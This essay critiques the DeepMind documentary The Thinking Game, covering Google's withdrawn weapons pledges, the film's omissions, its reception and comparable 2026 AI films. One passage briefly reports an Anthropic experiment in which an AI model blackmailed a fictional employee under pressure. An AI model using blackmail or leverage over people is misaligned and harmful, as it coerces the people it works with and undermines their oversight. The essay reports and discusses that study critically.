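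The film contains evidence against the second claim. If the program's victories started a space race with China, DeepMind helped to create the competition that now makes stopping look pointless. One speaker remarks that it is easier to land on the moon once somebody else has done it. Every leading laboratory can use this argument, and each makes it more convincing for the others by continuing. An agreement between them could stop this. The speaker who thinks AGI is inevitable says that handling it will take global coordination, and worries that humanity is getting worse at it. That is a reason to doubt that the laboratories will reach an agreement, but it doesn't show that they can't.

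Hassabis has since sounded more worried about the race, in which his own laboratory is trying to stay ahead. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he fears a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories and wants "smart regulation" that can keep up with them. A month earlier, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he said that all the leading laboratories were "quite focused" on AI systems that could speed up their own development. He expected this to make research faster but said it also carried risks.

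### What happened to Google's promise

The most concrete safeguard in the film comes up during the *StarCraft* passage. An interviewer says that when Google bought DeepMind, Hassabis got it to promise that the military would not use DeepMind's technology for surveillance. Hassabis confirms this and adds that technology is neutral in itself and that autonomous weapons are "just a very bad idea".

*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes a broader promise, covering any military or weapons use. Alexander Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, campaigned against Google's military contracts and resigned over one of them. His account is partisan, but he quotes the public statements and press reports at length.

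Google's public commitments once went further than the exchange in the film suggests. In its 2018 AI principles, Google ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. That year, DeepMind, Hassabis and Legg also signed a pledge never to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. On 4 February 2025, Google announced new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance, in a post that Hassabis co-wrote.

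*The Thinking Game* premiered eight months before that change, so Kohs can't have known about it when he finished the film. When the film reached British cinemas the month after the change, and YouTube that November, it still included the exchange about the promise, with no mention in the scene that Google had changed its policy.

Hassabis has defended the change in an interview that Turner quotes. He says that Google needs to work with governments because the world has become more dangerous and nobody can take the success of democratic values for granted. That is a serious reason for changing the policy. He also says, "Nothing's changed about our principles," because the benefits of a project must still substantially outweigh the risk of harm. This is hard to accept, since Google replaced a ban that ruled out certain work in advance with a balancing test that lets the company decide each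 time.

In April 2026 Google signed a classified agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports quoted by Turner, the contract states that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. More than 600 employees had signed a letter urging Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work.

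Turner considers the wording about weapons unenforceable. He also points out that Google can't weigh benefits against harms if it doesn't know how the military is using its AI. That is a strong objection to Hassabis's balancing test, although it doesn't show that the Pentagon has used Google's AI in an autonomous weapon. Google has also turned down some military work. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest for technology to control drone swarms, though it officially cited a lack of resources.

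Turner had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for limits and independent review on 1 April. Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it, but Google signed before they had done so. City AM found Hassabis sincere in the film but "somewhat too trusting" of his backers. By 2026 that judgement was too kind, because he had helped to remove the bans.

### DeepMind's history on screen

One speaker in the film recalls wondering, before the sale to Google, whether any commercial company would give the research time without demanding a return. Hassabis says DeepMind was able to "run independently in London" and do pure research without having to deal with products. That was a fair description of the early years, but not of the whole period Kohs filmed.

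Hassabis spent years trying to get DeepMind a separate legal structure, so that Google's need for profit would not control a future AGI. Turner mentions the attempt and says Hassabis lost. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google hurried to compete. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and the combined laboratory now builds the Gemini models that Google puts in its products. DeepMind had stopped being a pure research laboratory more than a year before the film premiered.

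Nobody mentions the failed bid for independence, ChatGPT or the merger in the first 73 minutes of *The Thinking Game*, which run up to the results of CASP14. The news clips at the start refer to an arms race without naming DeepMind's competitors. Nobody names the third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, either. He led DeepMind's health care work, left the laboratory in 2019 and went on to run Microsoft's consumer AI business.

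The same 73 minutes contain nothing about the Royal Free case, which involved DeepMind's first big medical project. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test an app that warned doctors of kidney injury. In 2017 Britain's data regulator found that the trust had broken data protection law, partly because it had not properly told patients. The regulator did not rule against DeepMind, and the case has nothing to do with proteins. But it was the best-known case in which DeepMind's efforts to improve medicine affected people who had never agreed to take part, and viewers could have used it to judge the film's picture of a laboratory that thinks about the ethics first.

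## How The Thinking Game was received and how it compares with other films about AI

### From Tribeca to YouTube

For its first year and a half, *The Thinking Game* had a small audience. After premiering at Tribeca on 7 June 2024, it played at festivals in Vancouver and Tallinn and at a few universities. Elon University described its screening that autumn as one of the first on an American campus, in *‘The Thinking Game’ award-winning documentary coming to Elon on Oct. 17*. According to Rotten Tomatoes, the film opened in a few American cinemas on 2 February 2025 and on paid streaming five days later. Dartmouth Films released it in Britain on 21 March.

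The film's audience grew sharply after DeepMind put it on its YouTube channel on 25 November 2025. In late December Hassabis announced that it had passed 200 million views in four weeks. Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) put the count close to 217 million on 30 December, and Cohen's Wall Street Journal article *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab* (2026) put it near 300 million on 16 January. The latest figure is 301,913,693 on 17 February 2026, from FindTube, a minor site that copies YouTube's data. The film therefore gained about six million views a day in its first five weeks, but far fewer after the middle of January.

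The film's YouTube view count is not a count of individual viewers. YouTube never published how long someone had to watch for an ordinary view to count, and the commonly cited 30-second rule applies to certain advertisements, according to PPC Land (2026). Since 24 August 2026 YouTube has counted a view from the first frame, but older videos kept their existing totals, so the change did not inflate the film's early figures. YouTube also discards some playbacks, such as when one person runs the same video on several devices, according to its *How engagement metrics are counted*.

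Neither Google nor DeepMind has said how much of the film people watched. The average view can be much shorter than the film, as it was for Michaël Trazzi's much smaller documentary about a hunger strike at DeepMind. Trazzi reported in *Funding gap to pay for a video editor and scriptwriter* that it drew 87,000 views and 2,600 hours of watching, which is less than two minutes per view for a video he had budgeted at 25 minutes. People may watch much more of *The Thinking Game*, but its 300 million views don't mean that 300 million people watched long enough to see AlphaFold succeed.

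The public count also combines ordinary views with views of the video as an advertisement, according to Google's *About YouTube ads and view metrics*. A company can therefore raise the count by paying to promote a video. But Google's announcement of the release doesn't mention paid promotion, and neither do the reports by Benzinga and The Express Tribune. No public document seems to show that Google advertised the film. FindTube also recorded 189,405 likes, or about one for every 1,600 views. This low rate could have many causes, including automatic playback and a general audience that rarely likes videos, so it can't show whether Google paid to promote the film.

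### Reviews and the charge of promotion

Very few professional critics reviewed the film, though many people eventually watched it. Rotten Tomatoes lists only two reviews, both with four stars out of five. Rich Cline, of Shadows on the Wall, found it snappy and unusually accessible. Victoria Luxford, in City AM, thought it would not calm fears about misuse but did at least show the intentions behind the technology. She also liked that it gave AI's critics time "without resorting to nightmare scenarios". Taylor (2025) was also friendly in *The Thinking Game (2024)*, calling the film "a relatable look into the future".

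Others were less comfortable with how closely the film kept to DeepMind's view of itself. Leslie Felperin, in the Guardian, found it competent and fluent, but with "more than a little flavour of corporate video" and some dimensions missing. The Reviews Hub's critic enjoyed the film but called it celebratory, its warnings muted, and described it as the scientists' own "self-propelled documentary". That phrase goes too far, because Kohs chose what to film and spent years filming it, but it does convey how little Hassabis is challenged on screen.

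The harshest review came from Next Best Picture, whose critic gave the film two out of ten and compared it to an advertisement. The critic complained that the few sceptics get only snippets of airtime before Hassabis and his colleagues reassure everyone. The complaint about airtime is fair, since the film spends only a little over six of its 83 minutes on the risks. But the critic also treats AlphaFold as a chatbot meant to replace vaccine scientists, and dismisses as baffling one of the film's more sensible comments about safety, that you can't afford to break things and fix them afterwards. The critic calls AI a "truly terrible creation" and would probably have disliked an independent film about DeepMind too.

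The Express Tribune, retelling Cohen's article, concedes that the film's portrait is "undeniably flattering" but says that critics who call it advertising "miss the point", because it makes a complex subject human and shows work that the public rarely sees. This defence, which may be the newspaper's own rather than Cohen's, doesn't answer the charge well, because a clever advertisement could do both.

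The value of the footage is a much better defence. DeepMind is unlikely to have let an unfriendly crew into the protein team's meetings for years, and no later interview could replace the scenes of the researchers' disappointment after CASP13. The Express Tribune also singles out a scene in which Hassabis casually suggests running AlphaFold on every known protein sequence and giving away the results. Historians will want that scene regardless of who paid for it, as well as the material Kohs left out, which might show how typical the chosen scenes were.

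Mansel Stimpson, in Film Review Daily, argued that the film set out to look back on a decade or so of research, not to debate the dangers of AI. He thought it an honest account that "never descends to being propagandist", even though Hassabis plainly believes in AGI. It is reasonable to judge a film by what it attempts, but Kohs raises the dangers himself and includes speakers who call AGI the most important event in human history, so the question of who controls it is part of his subject.

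### Accuracy, independence and completeness

Critics and defenders are partly answering different questions. A film paid for by its subject can be accurate and still leave out things that would change a viewer's mind.

*The Thinking Game* is mostly accurate about events. The most detailed complaints, from anonymous participants in a Hacker News discussion of the film, are about the claim that AlphaFold "solved" protein folding. AI researchers and ethicists seem to have written very little about the film under their own names. One Hacker News participant, who claimed a doctorate in molecular biology or biophysics, said that AlphaFold produces things that look like proteins and doesn't strictly obey physics. Given a sequence whose atoms would have to overlap, it sometimes still predicts a folded shape with high confidence.

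Another, who claimed to have competed in CASP, objected that the folding process remains unsolved and that even perfect predictions would do little to cure diseases. A third replied that scientists had always understood 90% accuracy as the level at which predictions become useful, and that the film never suggested anything more.

Nobody can check these people's credentials, but the point about medicine matters because the film returns to the hope of curing diseases throughout, starting with Hassabis's childhood. The third participant is right that AlphaFold was extremely useful anyway, and the film shows this well.

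The film's bigger problem is the impression it leaves about AGI. Even the sympathetic Stimpson wrote that the aim of AlphaFold was to create AGI "in its widest sense", although it is a specialised system. The Reviews Hub's critic described the film as being about "the scientists behind" AGI, Hassabis and Jumper, though nobody had built AGI. Kohs isn't responsible for every mistake reviewers make, but these are understandable because he tells the story of AlphaFold as the climax of a quest for AGI.

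The film has little independence from DeepMind. Google paid for it and owns the copyright, and DeepMind's channel is now its main outlet. Benzinga reports that when Hassabis celebrated the film's 200 million views, he thanked Krieg and Jonathan Fildes as its producers. Fildes seems to have been DeepMind's creative leader, so this suggests that his role as producer was more than nominal. Most of the people on screen are also connected to Hassabis. Of the 12 whom Film Review Daily lists, seven have worked at DeepMind, two are his parents and one, Eric Schmidt, used to run Google. The other two are Kenneth Cukier and the political scientist Margaret Levi. Viewers therefore can't assume that anyone looked for evidence against DeepMind, though none of this makes any particular scene false.

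The film is also far from complete. Besides the omissions already described, such as the Royal Free case and the failed attempt at independence from Google, it shows only steady progress from *Pong* to proteins, without examining whether DeepMind chose the right route to AGI. Huxiu's *DeepMind往事* (2026), an essay by a member of a Chinese AI laboratory, addresses that question. Its author turned to Hassabis's biography and documentary after he left as chief executive. In this account, Hassabis thought little of language models, OpenAI bet on them, and they overtook the reinforcement learning that had made DeepMind famous.

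The essay also reports that Hassabis described DeepMind to Elon Musk, an early investor, as a Manhattan Project with himself as its Oppenheimer. Its author admits that the essay is mostly gossip, so the claim needs better evidence. If it is true, it makes the scene in which Hassabis criticises Oppenheimer more interesting, and the film should have mentioned it.

### Three documentaries of 2026

Three documentaries released in 2026 help to show what a filmmaker gains from independence, since no AI laboratory appears to have paid for any of them. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, premiered at the Sundance festival in January and reached cinemas on 27 March. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know whether AI will ruin his child's future. He first interviews people who fear AI will wipe out humanity, then enthusiasts who expect it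 to make life much better, and eventually the heads of the leading laboratories, including Hassabis.

*Ghost in the Machine*, by Valerie Veatch, also premiered at Sundance. She began work on it after OpenAI invited her to try its video generator, Sora, and showed little interest when she objected to racist and sexist results. The American broadcaster's 2026 page for the film's September premiere on PBS credits support from the Ford Foundation and lists 38 speakers. Most are scholars and writers, several are low-paid workers who label data for AI companies, and none runs an AI laboratory.

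Nick Holt's *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* premiered at Tribeca on 6 June. Weitzman (2026), in *‘AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About’ Review*, found it enlightening and ominous. Holt interviews founders of AI who have dramatically changed their minds about it, beginning with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now considers warning people his main mission.

| Film | Who paid | Who speaks | Main risks | Request to viewers |
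|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Thinking Game* | Google | Mostly DeepMind staff, with a few outsiders | Weapons, surveillance, lost jobs, loss of control | Nothing specific |
| *The AI Doc* | Unclear; made by Hollywood producers | Safety campaigners, enthusiasts, ethicists, heads of laboratories | Extinction, a race between companies and countries | Share the film, host screenings, put pressure on governments and companies |
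| *Ghost in the Machine* | Ford Foundation, among others | Scholars, writers, data workers | Racism, exploited labour, environmental damage | Unclear |
| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | Unclear | Scientists and entrepreneurs who changed their minds | Dangers that AI's own founders now see | Unclear |

*The AI Doc* was made independently of the laboratories but has still been accused of helping them. The linguist Emily M. Bender gave interviews for both Sundance films and strongly prefers Veatch's. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call *The AI Doc* "a vehicle for hype of the doomer-booster variety". In the film, the people who fear AI and the people who sell it both describe a technology of almost unlimited power, and Roher doesn't check their claims. One speaker says that AI can find the patterns of the whole universe, and nobody objects. Muldowney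 and Bender also cite a Variety report that the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by it.

Bender is not a neutral judge, since Veatch's film largely shares her outlook. She and Muldowney also dismiss as "imaginary" the more powerful AI that both camps expect, a view that has become harder to defend as the technology has improved. But their complaint about fact-checking doesn't depend on that view, and a critic with very different opinions made the same complaint.

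In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the film of spreading panic. One of her examples is an Anthropic experiment in which an AI model blackmailed a fictional employee. A speaker in the film says the model learned to do this on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that the researchers had tried hundreds of prompts and put the model under heavy pressure to get that result. The film should have told viewers about the set-up, but it is still worrying that a model will blackmail somebody under pressure when nobody has trained it to.

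Weiss-Blatt also rejects the claim that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, and lists laws on competition, privacy, discrimination and consumer protection that already apply to AI. These laws mostly cover how companies use AI and treat people. They have little bearing on whether a company may build a more dangerous model, which seems to be what the speaker meant. Her criticism is also partisan, but she is right that Roher should have challenged his guests more often.

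Reviewers thought Roher, who also interviewed Hassabis, was too gentle with his subjects. He failed to press the people in charge even though he didn't need Google's money or years of goodwill from DeepMind. Some of what looks like corporate influence in *The Thinking Game* may therefore be a common weakness of documentaries built around impressive people who have agreed to talk. A different owner would not have removed that weakness, though Google's ownership makes it harder to excuse.

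Veatch avoided the problem by leaving out the heads of laboratories, which let her cover subjects that Kohs hardly touches, such as the conditions of data workers. She also spends a good deal of time on the past. According to Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*, early chapters trace some of the statistics behind machine learning to Karl Pearson and other supporters of eugenics, the movement to control who has children. This history is worth knowing, but a statistical method can work well and do good whatever its inventor believed. A viewer who saw only her film would have a poor idea of why biologists were so excited about AlphaFold.

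Holt's speakers have an advantage over Kohs's, because someone who turns against his life's work usually has less to gain than someone defending it and is more believable. But a film about people who changed their minds will underrepresent those who looked at the same evidence and didn't, so it can't show how common Hinton's fears are among researchers.

*The AI Doc* differs most from Kohs's film in calling on its audience to act. It ends with an appeal from Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, and a code that takes viewers to a website. When the film reached Netflix, the Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) urged people to share it with five others and host screenings to create "massive public pressure". In Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), Harris responds to the argument that AGI is coming whatever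 any one laboratory does. He says the race will change once the competitors are more afraid of everybody losing than of losing to each other. This is a theory of how the competitors might stop, which *The Thinking Game* lacks, but frightened governments and companies might race harder instead of cooperating.

It is hard to tell whether any of these films has changed what an AI laboratory does. Trazzi thinks his did, though it had only 87,000 views. He reports that friends at DeepMind commented on it and that, a couple of weeks after its release, Hassabis said he would pause AI development if everyone else did. Only the timing connects the film to Hassabis's statement, and under his condition DeepMind would not have to pause until all its competitors agreed to.
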